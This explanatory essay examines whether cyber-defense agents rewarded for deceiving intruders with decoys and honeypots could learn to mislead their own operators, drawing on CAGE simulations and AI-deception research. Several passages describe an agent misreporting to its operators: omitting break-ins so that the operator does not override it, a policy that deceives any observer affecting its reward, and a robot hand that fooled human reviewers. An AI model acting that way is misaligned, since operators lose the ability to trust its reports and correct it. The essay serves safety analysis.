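# Whether cyber-defense agents trained to deceive attackers could learn to deceive their operators

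## Decoys, honeypots and the difference between attacker and operator

Cyber deception defends a computer network by misleading whoever breaks into it. Defenders plant passwords that open nothing, files full of invented data and machines that no employee uses, and then watch for anyone who touches them. For decades people did this by hand. Researchers and security companies now give part of the job to software, including defense agents, which watch a network and choose defensive actions without a human approving each one. Developers can train such an agent by rewarding it when an intruder falls for a trick. But the agent's operators also rely on the information it gives them, and it is an open question whether training it to mislead intruders could make it mislead its operators too.

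### Bait on a real network

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a honeypot as a system, or a resource such as a file on a server, meant to attract intruders "like honey is attractive to bears". But the NIST security control on the subject, whose text appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-26 Mappings*, treats honeypots as one kind of decoy. It is clearer to use "decoy" for a fake service, file or credential (a username and password, say) that defenders place on a real network to mislead an attacker, and "honeypot" for a whole fake system that they build to attract attackers, delay them and record what they do. Under the NIST control, either one should be isolated so that malicious code caught in it does not spread to the systems the organization needs.

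Bait misleads the attacker and informs the defender. An employee doing ordinary work has no reason to open a fake payroll database, so a login there nearly always deserves an alert. Ferguson-Walter (2022), a US government researcher, summarized a series of experiments in which experienced red teamers (professionals who attack networks to test them) worked on networks with decoys. The decoys slowed and confused the red teamers and set off alerts that revealed their presence.

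The best-known early case began in August 1986, when an intruder got into the computers of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. The first clue was a 75-cent accounting error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* (1989). *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, by the astronomer Stoll (1988), describes how the staff let the intruder carry on instead of locking him out, while they printed his every keystroke and tried to trace him. Over ten months they watched him try about 450 computers and get into more than 30, but his connections were too short for telephone technicians to follow the line further than a particular German city.

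The staff wrote fictitious memos for the intruder to find, describing how computers would support the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defense program. They added a mailing list and form letters from an invented secretary. The files had alarms, and only their owner and a system manager had permission to open them. The intruder had by then given himself a system manager's powers, and he spent more than an hour reading the files, long enough for the technicians to finish the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to the invented secretary, asking to join the mailing list and requesting classified information. The letter convinced Stoll that he was looking at attempted espionage. In March 1989 a West German official announced the arrest of three hackers for allegedly selling military passwords and codes to the Soviets.

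Few defenders consider it dishonest to mislead intruders with decoys, because intruders have no right to be on the network or to have accurate information about it, and the network's owner has approved the deception. Official guidance has accepted this view fairly recently. In 2021, ISACA's *Novel Ideas From NIST for Fighting APTs* said that new NIST guidance "opens the door" to deception as a legitimate part of security. The draft revision of that guidance, NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (2025), includes a requirement to use concealment and misdirection "to mislead adversaries". (CUI is controlled unclassified information, meaning sensitive government data that is not secret.) NIST's reasons are practical. Misdirection makes it harder for attackers to pick their targets, gives defenders more time, and makes attackers more likely to expose themselves. NIST published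 the final edition, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, in May 2026.

The approval has limits. Under the NIST control on decoys, some uses may require consulting the organization's lawyers first, and Stoll warned against using bait indiscriminately. More importantly, the approval covers only misleading adversaries and does not extend to misleading the people who run the network.

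### Who sees what

The attacker is the intruder, human or automated. The operator is the person or team that runs the defense agent and relies on its reports. The defense agent can affect what each of them sees.

The attacker sees which machines on the network answer, which services they seem to offer, and what the files contain. The operator sees alerts, logs and written reports, some from the agent itself and some from separate instruments. Ideally, false information reaches only the attacker, and the operator's view stays accurate.

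Stoll's laboratory took care to deceive the intruder without misleading its own staff. He regularly read the staff's email, so they planted several false messages there to make him feel safe and passed the real news by telephone. When he seemed about to download something sensitive, they could inject noise into his connection that looked like an ordinary network fault. They monitored him with printers and recorders attached to the incoming lines, outside the computers he controlled. Even with a system manager's powers, he could not see these monitors or alter what they had printed. Each deception was also the work of a person who knew it was false and could tell colleagues.

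Automation weakens that last safeguard. *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries* is by Aaron Sant-Miller of Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells deception software. He traces the practice from Stoll through the Honeynet Project, which formalized honeypots in the late 1990s, to products aimed at attackers who themselves use AI (the firm writes "SI" for AI). He describes a set-up in which people write a playbook that fixes where traps go and what happens when one fires. An automated engine then carries it out, watches the traps and makes adjustments "within defined limits". Booz Allen claims that its strongest configuration cut attackers' success by more than 95 percent against a baseline without deception. That figure comes from the vendor's own controlled tests of its own product, so it should be treated with some caution. The division of labor is more relevant here, because the software handles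 the encounter with the attacker and people learn about it from the data the software collects.

Operators have little choice but to rely on software for this. In the 2025 draft, NIST says the volume of information from security tools may overwhelm even a well-resourced team, and recommends automated analysis, including machine learning. It adds that humans should monitor the machine learning, because a sophisticated attacker may be able to retrain it to classify malicious activity as benign. NIST's warning is about attackers, but a defense agent whose own training made its reports wrong would leave the operator just as misinformed.

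### Deception without intent

Whether software can deceive depends on the definition of deception, and many definitions mention intent. In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics and policy of AI, discusses two definitions. Bond and Robinson call deception "false communication to the benefit of the communicator", while Whaley requires that the deceiver provide the information with the intent to manipulate someone. Roff argues that such intent takes a theory of mind, meaning some understanding of oneself and an ability to reason about what others want and believe. She did not think the AI agents of her day had one, but she did not think this settled the question either. An agent that doesn't understand what deception is can still learn to hide information, or to supply false information, because doing so helps it reach a goal.

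An outsider can check for deception if the definition leaves out intent. Deception, in this sense, is behavior that creates a false belief in another party and persists because that belief benefits the deceiver. Where the attacker is a program, "belief" just means the information it acts on. Trained deception is the special case in which training strengthened the behavior because the false belief raised the agent's reward. Suppose an agent takes a server offline to clean it, and the attacker wrongly concludes that the server no longer exists. If the agent was rewarded for the cleaning, the attacker's mistake is a side effect. But if an agent sets up a fake server and is rewarded because the attacker wastes twenty minutes on it, that is trained deception, even if nothing in the software resembles a wish to fool anyone.

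Roff also separates acts of commission, in which an agent sends misinformation, from acts of omission, in which it withholds information or hides. Her examples of commission include cyber-defense agents that learn to signal misinformation. To illustrate omission, she imagines a badly specified tax assistant that leaves income off a return to reduce the chance that its user owes money. Network defense involves both, since a defender can set up a fake database (commission) or hide a real one from an attacker's scan (omission).

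The difference between false statements and omissions matters more when an agent reports to its operator than when it deceives an attacker. The operator can check a false statement against the facts, but a report that leaves something out may contain no false statement to check.

Misreporting means telling the operator something that the agent's own information contradicts, or leaving out what the operator needs so as to mislead. Take one incident. At two in the morning an attacker logs in to a payroll server, copies forty files and moves on to a decoy database that the defense agent has just started. The agent then cuts the connection. The operator needs to know about any theft, and reads one of these reports over breakfast:

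| What the report tells the operator | What the agent's own records hold | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker reached only the decoy | Forty payroll files copied | Misreporting by commission |
| The attacker went into a decoy and the agent disconnected him | Forty payroll files copied | Misreporting by omission, if the gap is no accident |
| The attacker reached only the decoy | No trace of the copying, because a sensor failed | Honest error |
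| Forty files copied; the attacker then went into a decoy (address withheld) | The copying and the decoy's address | Authorized secrecy, if the operator set that rule |

The first and third reports are word for word the same, so telling misreporting from honest error requires comparing the report with the information the agent had. Even that may not settle a single case, since a language model can garble a log that it has in full. Over many reports, the two should be easier to distinguish, because garbling should produce mistakes in all directions, including some that make the agent look worse than it was. If the errors and gaps fall mostly where the truth would have reduced the agent's reward or approval, chance is a poor explanation. The same pattern gives "so as to mislead" a meaning for software that may have no intentions.

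Authorized secrecy is common in cyber deception and should not count against an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* covers a pilot by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in which 90% of organizations preferred not to advertise that they use deception. (Disclosure may help them, since some evidence suggests that attackers become less confident once they know that a company runs honeypots.) Stoll's group likewise told only a few trusted sites what it was doing. Such secrecy is acceptable because the operator knows the rule and can lift it. An agent is following orders when it keeps decoy addresses out of a ticket that the whole company can read, but not when it withholds them from the operator who asks for them.

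### How training shapes an agent

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. The reward is a number that the developers' formula computes after each action or at the end of an episode. The policy is the learned rule that gives each possible action a probability based on what the agent observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over an episode. The agent gets no separate instruction about what the developers meant, so if their formula leaves out the accuracy of reports, the reward does not directly encourage accurate ones.

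Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, such as a large language model already trained on an enormous body of text, on a smaller, specific set of data or tasks. It can use reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning changes numerical weights that the model also uses for other work, so training for one task can alter behavior on another.

Generalization means that trained behavior carries over to situations absent from training. Developers depend on it, because an agent that could defend only the exact network it practiced on would be useless, but they cannot choose how far it goes. They hope that an agent that has learned to mislead an attacker on one network will mislead a different attacker on another. The question is whether it would also mislead its operators.

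### Two kinds of defense agent

The answer may well differ between two quite different sorts of software.

One kind of agent is a small policy that takes in a coded description of the network and picks from a fixed list of actions, such as inspecting a machine, removing a program, restoring a server from backup or starting a decoy. Researchers train such policies in simulated networks, including the CAGE environments. The policy produces no text, so it cannot lie in words. It could still distort what the operator sees if the list includes actions that do so, such as switching off a sensor or adding decoys that the operator's inventory counts as real machines. The question is whether training that rewards misleading attackers also makes the policy favor actions that leave the operator's alerts or logs wrong, because those errors increase its reward. Designers can read the whole list in advance,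 and if no action on it affects the operator's view, the policy cannot misreport, whatever it has learned.

The other is a language-model agent, which can write as well as act. It could write fake documents for the attacker, like Stoll's missile-defense memos, and a minute later write the incident report for the operator, using the same weights for both. It isn't limited to a list of permitted sentences. Because language models make false statements for many reasons, a test would have to compare two copies of one model, only one of them fine-tuned with rewards for misleading attackers. Both would get the same incident and the same logs, and the question is whether the fine-tuned copy misreports to its operator more often than the other.

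Developers can also combine the two, using a small policy to choose actions and a separate language model to describe them to the operator. Only the policy is trained to use decoys, so any false report from the language model needs another explanation.

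## How a defense agent is rewarded for deceiving an attacker

The easiest defense agents to examine are small policies trained in simulators, because researchers have published the network, the list of actions and the formula for the reward. Many come from CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition to build software that defends a simulated company network. It ran from April to July 2022, according to *CAGE Challenge* by TTCP, a defense-research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The organizers wanted defenses that adapt at machine speed, according to the TTCP CAGE working group's *Call for Submissions*, so they released CybORG, a simulator in which a defending program and an attacking program each act once per time step. People kept using the scenario after the competition ended, and Le and Stadler (2025) counted more than 35 methods for training a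 defender on it in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*.

### The network and the moves

The simulated network supports a factory and has thirteen machines in three groups. The first has five ordinary user machines. The second has three enterprise servers and the machine the defender works from. The third has three operational machines and the operational server, which must keep running for the network to serve its purpose.

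The attacker is a program with a fixed script, which Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), some of whom helped to create the challenge, describe in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. The attacker starts every episode with root access (full administrator control) on one user machine, and the defender can never evict it from there. It then discovers the other machines in a group, scans one of them for the services it runs, exploits a weak service to get in, and escalates to root access if the exploit didn't already provide it. Once it has root access on the operational server, it starts disrupting that server's work.

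There are two active scripts. "B-line" knows the layout and heads for the operational server by the shortest route. "Meander" doesn't know the layout, and tries to take every machine in a group before it moves on. (A third script does nothing, which tests whether the defender can leave a quiet network alone.)

The defender can't see where the attacker is. At each step it receives a row of bits, a fixed number for each machine, recording signs such as a scan or an alarm. These signs are unreliable. Simulated users set off false alarms, and some real intrusions set off none, according to Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, an account by an Apple team that entered the competition. The defender then chooses one action:

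- Sleep, which does nothing.
- Monitor, which takes a broad look at the whole network.
- Analyze, which inspects one machine closely.
- Remove, which throws the attacker off a machine, but only if it has not yet gained root access.
- Restore, which resets a machine to a clean state and works even against root access.
- Start a decoy, such as a fake web server or a fake file-transfer server, on a chosen machine.

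Wolk and colleagues count seven decoy services. Kiely and colleagues also say seven in one place, but they name eight, and eight fits their total of 145 possible actions. Sleep and monitor need no target, and the agent can aim each of the other eleven actions, including the eight decoys, at any of thirteen machines (2 + 11 × 13 = 145). Two of the eight decoys imitate the same kind of file-transfer service, which may be why some people count them as one.

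### What the reward counts

At every step the simulator adds up these amounts:

| Event | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Each user machine where the attacker has root access | −0.1 |
| Each server where the attacker has root access | −1 |
| The defender restores a machine | −1 |
| The attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 |
| The defender starts a decoy | 0 |

The sum leaves out the one user machine that the attacker always holds, so a perfect defense scores 0 and any other defense scores below 0. Published accounts differ on when the penalty for a machine applies. Le and Stadler apply it as soon as the attacker has any access to the machine, while Kiely and colleagues apply it only for root access, as do Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*.

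No line in the table rewards the defender for deceiving anyone. Le and Stadler's formal model keeps two lists for every machine: the services now running on it, and the services the attacker found there at its last scan. Starting a decoy adds an entry to the first list, and the attacker's next scan copies that entry to the second. From then on, the attacker holds a false belief, in the sense that it will act on an entry with no real service behind it. An exploit aimed at a decoy always fails. The reward formula uses the attacker's level of access to each machine and the defender's last action, but neither list.

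So a decoy raises the defender's reward only by averting penalties. This still counts as trained deception, because a decoy in CAGE 2 can stop an attacker only through the false entry in the attacker's list. If training makes decoys more frequent because they raise the reward, it does so because they misled the attacker.

### A worked example

In a simplified example, an enterprise server runs two real services and three decoys. The attacker has already scanned the server and picks one of the five services at random at every step, regardless of earlier failures. Any attack on a real service gives it root access at once, and the defender does nothing more. These assumptions are illustrative, and only the penalty of 1 per step for a lost server comes from the challenge.

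The first attempt hits a real service with probability 2/5. Without decoys the attacker would be in for certain, so the expected penalty for that step falls from 1 to 0.4. After *n* attempts the attacker is still locked out with probability (3/5)ⁿ, and the penalties add up as follows:

| Steps | Chance that the attacker is in | Total expected penalty with decoys | Total penalty without decoys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
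| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.82 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 8.51 | 10 |

The gap between the last two columns levels off at 1.5 points, because an attacker that succeeds with probability 2/5 fails 1.5 times on average before it gets in. The decoys can make a larger difference at the operational server, which the attacker is trying to reach through this one. The defender loses 10 points for each step of disruption there. If the decoys delay that disruption by 1.5 steps, the defender loses 15 fewer points.

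An attacker that never tried the same decoy twice would reduce the saving, because its average number of failures would drop from 1.5 to 1. The actual scripts also don't choose evenly among services. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024), which describes a repaired and extended version of the simulator, lists a number for each exploit, from 0.1 for guessing a login password to 7 for an attack on a file-transfer server. These numbers appear to rank the attacker's preferences. If they do, a fake file-transfer server should attract far more attempts than it would if the attacker chose evenly.

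The example also leaves out how a good defender uses the extra time. It can analyze the machine under attack and remove the attacker while removal still works, which carries no penalty. Restoring the machine later loses a point and wipes out any decoys on it. The main drawback of placing a decoy is that it takes a turn, so the agent can't inspect or clean anything else in that step.

### What the trained policies did

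The agent learns by trial and error, without being shown this arithmetic. Le and Stadler, for instance, trained a neural network with two layers of 64 units, tiny by the standards of language models, on 400 rounds of 100 simulated attacks, each 100 steps long, for a total of four million steps. They used a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Most of the stronger competition entries also used PPO. Early in training, the agent starts decoys more or less at random. When a decoy happens to be running before a scan, the penalties tend to be smaller, and the algorithm makes that choice slightly more likely next time. The agent never sees an example of deception or an explanation of what a decoy is for.

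The top entries scored much better than simple defenses on the competition's own measure. Wolk and colleagues report that a defender that did nothing scored about −3,112 over the full set of tests, and one that only restored machines scored about −824. The winning entry, from Cardiff University, scored −54.57, and Wolk and colleagues' best entry came second with −57.14.

The runner-up started many decoys, mostly of four types. The winner used far fewer, and mainly analyzed machines and removed the attacker before it could gain root access. Another strong entry used six types of decoy. Kiely and colleagues compared the action counts of all three and found quite different strategies with fairly similar rewards. One would expect this when agents are rewarded for keeping the attacker out, because deception is one of several ways to do that, and an agent that learns to find intruders quickly has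 less use for decoys.

The same analysis shows agents adjusting their decoys to the attacker and the length of the episode. Against B-line, the runner-up kept starting one kind of fake file-transfer server, which suits an opponent that repeats itself. Against Meander, it spread many kinds of decoy around the network and restored machines more often. The winner used proportionally more decoys in short episodes and relied more on detection and removal in long ones. These figures are limited evidence of strategy, though, because they give the share of each type of action but not the situation in which the agent chose it. Two agents with similar shares might therefore behave differently, as Kiely and colleagues acknowledge.

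### Rewarding deception directly

A designer can also write the deception into the objective. In a simple version, the agent maximizes

total reward = task reward + λ × (error in the attacker's beliefs)

where λ is a number, zero or higher, that sets how much the designer will pay for a false belief. CAGE 2 corresponds to λ = 0. With any higher value, misleading the attacker pays even when it prevents no damage.

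*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) develops this idea for an observer who tries to infer an agent's reward from its actions. For example, an enemy who sees where a patrol drone goes might infer which site it protects. The method adds a term to the agent's objective that favors actions that lead the observer to a wrong conclusion. The designer can choose a particular wrong conclusion or accept any. The agent earns less reward from its task as a result.

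Cyberwheel, a training environment from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lets researchers easily replace the reward formula, and its developers first demonstrated it by training an agent to place decoys. A designer using such an environment could give the agent a point whenever the attacker touches a decoy. If an attacker would spend ten steps on decoys when left alone, an agent that disconnects it after the first touch would earn 1 point, while an agent that lets it continue would earn 10. Under the CAGE 2 table, both would earn 0 for those steps, as long as the attacker took no machine in the meantime. Rewarding each touch may be sensible for a honeypot that exists to study intruders. On a working network, the designer would need to add a penalty for leaving an intruder connected, or the agent could learn to keep attackers busy with decoys instead of removing them.

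With the direct approach, the designer at least has to specify whose beliefs should be wrong. The CAGE 2 formula doesn't refer to anyone's beliefs, which matters to the argument that an agent trained to deceive attackers could also come to deceive its operators.

### Messages to other agents, none to an operator

None of the 145 actions available to an agent in CAGE 2 sends a message to a person. The simulation includes users, who generate harmless traffic and false alarms, but no operator who reads alerts or asks what happened. In a real company, an operator would notice some side effects of the agent's actions, such as an unfamiliar service on a machine or a restored server whose evidence is gone, and might be misled by them. Penalties in the simulation depend on the true state of the machines, so the agent would gain nothing by making an intrusion look smaller than it was.

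CAGE Challenge 4, released in February 2024, comes closer to having such a channel. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes a military base whose zones are divided among five defense agents. Some of the agents can send each other 8-bit messages, and the entrants decide what these mean. For example, an entrant might let one bit mean "my zone is under attack". The messages go only to other defense agents. The published description includes no message to a human operator, so an experiment on misreporting in this environment would have to add one.

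An agent could in principle send its teammates false messages, but the whole defending team shares the penalties, so misleading a teammate about an attack would usually reduce the agent's own reward. The team loses points when users can't work, when they reach a service that the attacker has compromised, and when the attacker disrupts a machine. The amounts depend on the zone and the stage of the mission. In the operational zone where a mission is under way, the team loses 10 points each time a user's local work fails and each time the attacker disrupts a machine. The table again has no separate entry for deception.

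Decoys in CAGE 4 give the defender more information than those in the worked example, because any contact with one sets off an alert, as with bait on a real network. The attacker can probe a machine for decoys, but the probe misses half of the machines that have them and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of those that don't. If 60 percent of machines ran decoys (an invented figure), about 45 percent of the machines that passed the probe would still have one.

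### Language models as honeypots

Language models usually have a different role in cyber deception, acting as the fake system itself. An ordinary honeypot often answers from a script, and a patient intruder can find a command that the script doesn't cover. A language model can generate a response to nearly any command.

Usually, a small server program accepts the intruder's login, as a real machine would. When the intruder types a command, the program sends it to a language model, along with standing instructions and a record of the session so far. The model writes what a real machine might have printed, and the program passes it back. Separate software saves everything for the defenders. The session record keeps the pretense consistent. If the intruder creates a folder and lists the directory a minute later, the folder should be there, even though no disk holds it.

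The standing instructions typically tell the model to act as a Linux server with a particular name, particular users and plausible files, to print only what a terminal would print, and never to explain itself or mention that it is a language model. shelLM, presented in *LLM in the Shell* (Sladić et al., 2023), works this way. Its developers shaped its behavior through the prompt, then asked security researchers to try it and mark which answers they would have expected from a real Linux server.

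A honeypot like this deceives attackers because someone instructed it to. The model may draw on a great deal of earlier training, but no one adjusted its weights according to whether an intruder believed it. Its deception therefore does not count as trained, and we could learn little from prompted honeypots about how rewarding deception changes a model.

Some developers do train the model. Otal and Canbaz, in *LLM Honeypot* (2024), fine-tuned an openly available model on attackers' commands and the responses to them. This is a borderline case of training a model to deceive, because the model learned to produce what a real machine would print, and the training didn't take the intruder's beliefs into account. The same training would suit a harmless tool for teaching people Linux. A developer could train the model to deceive in the full sense by using reinforcement learning to reward it for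 every extra minute an intruder stays.

Whether a honeypot's model can report to the operator depends on how the developers build the rest of the system. If ordinary software saves the session, the operator can read exactly what the intruder typed and what the model answered, and the model cannot alter that record. The model reports to the operator only if the developers also ask it to summarize the session.

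When an agent combines RL with a language model, what it learns depends on which part the reward trains. If a small RL policy places the decoys and a language model writes the documents inside them, the developers could use the reward to train the language model too, and it would then learn which invented documents keep an attacker busy. Castro and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), instead placed language-model agents in CAGE 4, some of them on teams with RL agents, and designed a protocol for the two kinds to communicate. Part of the appeal was that a language model can explain its actions in words, which an RL policy cannot do, though those explanations can be false.

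### A false label that nobody trained

A defense system can produce false information for reasons unrelated to training. Emerson and colleagues reviewed the CAGE 2 code and found that the simulator mislabeled a Vsftpd decoy (a fake file-transfer server) as an Apache decoy (a fake web server). An agent that passed this label on to an operator would be reporting a web server it had never started. That would be an honest error, because the agent's own information was wrong. Fixing the code would correct the label without changing the agent's policy.

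Another bug they found is more troublesome. On certain machines, the defender's observations omitted some of the attacker's exploits, so the agent detected far fewer of them. Reports based on those observations would repeatedly leave out real intrusions. Because every omission would make the defense look better than it was, a reader might conclude that the agent had learned to hide its failures. An untrained policy in the same simulator would have the same blind spots, so comparing the two would expose the mistake.

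## The case that trained deception could spread to operators

CAGE 2 has no operator, and its reward doesn't depend on reports. So anyone who thinks deception could spread from attackers to operators has to explain how training that never involved an operator would change what the agent tells its operator. There are at least four possible explanations: a skill at manipulating beliefs that works on anybody, a goal that training doesn't fully determine, a change in a language model's general character, and an incentive that arises when the operator's decisions affect the agent's score. Each depends on a different assumption, so one could be wrong without ruling out the others. How well they apply also differs greatly between small policies and language-model agents.

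All four start from the premise that AI systems learn to deceive when deception is rewarded, and the evidence for that is good. *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park et al., 2023) describes over a dozen systems that had learned to deceive others, including a poker program that bluffs and a Diplomacy program that lied to its allies although its developers had tried to make it honest. Park explained in a statement in Scimex's *Byte-size lies* that deception generally turned out to be the best way to do well at the training task. But in the survey's reinforcement-learning examples, the system deceived whatever it had to get past to earn the reward, such as an opponent, a safety test or a human judge. None of those systems learned to deceive an opponent and then began to deceive its operators.

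### A shared skill

An agent can deceive attackers more reliably if it can predict what they will conclude from what they see. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, 2021) describes cyber deception as an attempt "to understand and influence an attacker" who is already inside the network. Operators also draw conclusions from what they see on the network, so an agent that can predict and shape an attacker's beliefs might be able to do the same with an operator's.

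A program for hidden-role games, in which some players secretly work against the rest, shows what a general version of the skill could look like. When the program is on the traitors' side, it calculates how each available action would change the other players' estimates of which side it is on, then picks one that helps its side while keeping the chance of exposure low (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*). If we replace the players with an operator, and the question "is this player a traitor?" with "has someone broken into server 3?", much the same procedure could choose the wording of a misleading incident report. However, Starace and colleagues think this particular program can't work outside its game. It needs a fixed set of players with identifiable roles, a limited list of visible actions, and opponents who reason about the probability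 of each role.

Some defensive deception uses false messages, which are closer than decoys to the reports an agent writes for its operators. Grant and Henderson, in *Evaluating Deception Theories for Applicability to Cyber Operations*, note that delaying an intruder's commands, giving false excuses and lying about the results may sometimes work better than a honeypot. A language model that learns to tell an intruder "backup failed, disk full" when the disk is half empty is learning to falsify the kind of status message that operators read every day.

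This assumes that the agent has learned a general way to predict observers, which a small policy probably hasn't. Le and Stadler's tiny network faced scripted attackers, and it could get most of the available reward by following a rule such as "start a fake file-transfer server after a scan", without representing anyone's beliefs. That rule wouldn't help it mislead a person who reads a log.

The assumption is much easier to accept for a language model, but then it's unclear how much the decoy training adds. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which a burglar asks GPT-4 which room holds the expensive item. GPT-4, which nobody had trained to defend a network, pointed to the wrong room in 98 percent of trials.

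An agent with the skill also wouldn't necessarily use it on its operator. Roff argues in IEEE Spectrum that deception becomes much more likely once a system can both understand what others believe and act to influence it. That may be true in general, but it leaves open whom the system would deceive. A shared skill would make any misreporting to the operator more effective, but something else would have to cause the misreporting.

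Starace and colleagues argue that deceptive techniques transfer from games to higher-stakes uses such as fraud, identity theft and disinformation. An earlier review of 18 papers, on games and on cybersecurity, found that low-stakes and high-stakes systems share training methods, objectives and patterns of interaction. But this is not evidence that deception would spread to operators, because it concerns people reusing a published method to build another system. For a defense agent to start misleading its operators, its own trained weights would have to produce the new behavior. Starace and colleagues draw this distinction in their scale of research risk, whose second level includes processes that could transfer "even if the specific trained weights cannot". Park and colleagues' worry is also about what developers build next, since they fear that research on game-playing systems could help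 deceptive products proliferate.

### A goal that training leaves open

Training rewards an agent for its actions in the situations it meets, and many different rules can produce those same actions. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, point out that this can happen even when the reward formula is sound, because the system often learns a simpler goal that correlated with the reward during training. They compare it to a student who comes to care about an A+ for its own sake and so cheats on the final exam.

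For a defense agent, training may leave open whose beliefs it may manipulate. Consider two policies:

- Policy A misleads attackers and reports truthfully to the operator.
- Policy B misleads anyone whose beliefs affect its reward.

Suppose an attacker gets root access to one of the three enterprise servers for a single step. Under the CAGE 2 formula, the agent loses 1 point for the break-in and another for restoring the server. A cautious operator who hears about the break-in would have the other two servers restored as well, although the attacker never reached them, and the agent would lose 1 more point for each.

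| Setting | What policy A does | What policy B does | Reward for A | Reward for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training without reports | Misleads the attacker | Misleads the attacker | −2 | −2 |
| Training with reports that nobody scores | Also reports truthfully | Also reports, truthfully or not, since no report affects the reward | −2 | −2 |
| Operator reads the report and can override the agent | Reports the break-in; the operator orders two more restorations | Reports a quiet night; the operator does nothing | −4 | −2 |

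In the first two settings the two policies always earn the same reward, so the reward gives the training algorithm no reason to prefer A. More training of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would only produce more ties. Nothing that the formula counts depends on what an operator believes. Once the operator can override the agent, those beliefs affect the operator's orders, the orders change the state of the machines, and the two policies come apart. (Usually nobody computes a reward after deployment. The last row gives what the formula would have produced, and policy B acts as it does because of what it learned earlier.)

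Policy B would sometimes report honestly. If the attacker had spread to the other two servers, the extra restorations could save more points than they lost, and B would report the break-in to get them. So a developer who tested B only on incidents where the operator's help was useful could find that every report was honest.

An agent could also learn to deceive its operators when its reward explicitly depends on errors in the attacker's beliefs. If the attacker is the only observer in training, an agent that learns to mislead every observer will act the same way there as one that learns to mislead only the attacker. Chen and colleagues describe a general framework for such training, in which the agent's reward depends partly on what an observer believes about its goals, and they note that the observer "could be a human, another agent, or a monitoring system".

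This mechanism assumes that training produces something like policy B. The ties in the table show only that the reward doesn't rule B out, not that B is likely. B might be the simpler rule, since it needs no distinction between attackers and operators, but a rule that is short in English isn't necessarily easy for a neural network to learn. A CAGE 2 policy receives a row of bits about machines and nothing about an operator, so it has probably learned a narrower rule than either A or B, about scans and services. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about burglars and employers, so it could represent either policy. Which one it learned would depend heavily on what it was like before the decoy training.

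### A changed self-image

The next mechanism applies only to language models. They learn from text by all sorts of writers, so they can write like an honest clerk or a con artist. Developers then train them further to write as a helpful and mostly honest assistant by default. "Self-image" is a loose name for that default, the kind of speaker the model writes as when the prompt doesn't specify one. The term doesn't imply that the model has any view of itself.

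Rewarding a model for lying to attackers could shift its default from a trustworthy assistant toward a deceiver, which would then also write the reports to the operator. Policy B misreports only when it gains by doing so, but a model whose default had shifted might mislead the operator for no benefit, for example about an incident it had handled perfectly.

The main reason to take the risk of deception spreading to operators seriously is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts behaving badly more broadly. Chen and colleagues list such spread between domains as a possible origin of deception in AI systems.

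For trained deception to spread to operators, the training examples would have to fit a general deceiver better than a loyal guard who lies only to intruders. An example with invented numbers shows how much this could depend on the prompts. Before training, the loyal guard is 99 times as likely as the general deceiver to be the character behind the model's words. If every training prompt states that the person typing is an intruder, both characters would lie, so the odds stay at 99 to 1. But suppose the prompts show only a user asking for a list of files, and the model is rewarded for giving a false one. A general deceiver might give a false list nine times in ten, and a loyal guard only one time in ten, when it happened to suspect an intruder. Each example then multiplies the odds in the deceiver's favor by nine, and after three examples the deceiver is ahead by about 7 to 1.

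Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the comparison suggests that the framing of the deception could matter more than its amount. The usual instructions for a language-model honeypot are closer to the second case, because a developer could write them without saying that the user is an intruder.

Starace and colleagues are pessimistic that developers could reverse a shift in the default if one occurred. They cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who deliberately trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. The behavior survived reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) and adversarial training (training on prompts meant to provoke the bad behavior), and the adversarial training taught the models to conceal it better. Starace and colleagues infer that unintended deception would be considerably harder to remove.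 That inference seems too strong, because Hubinger's team built the behavior in on purpose and tied it to a trigger, while an accidental side effect of decoy training might be weaker and easier to train away.

### An incentive to mislead the operator

An agent could also misreport because its training rewards it for doing so. Suppose developers want an agent that needs little supervision, so they add an operator to the simulation and subtract a point each time the operator overrides the agent. Training then includes the last row of the table, which pushes the algorithm toward policy B.

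Learning to deceive this way takes little sophistication, as an example from Park and colleagues shows. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using approval from people watching through a camera. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be holding the ball, and the reviewers approved. The system had no information about the reviewers or their beliefs. It repeated movements that had earned approval, and appearing to grasp the ball earned as much approval as grasping it. So an incentive, unlike the shared skill, could lead even a small policy to deceive its operator, as long as one of its actions changed what the operator saw.

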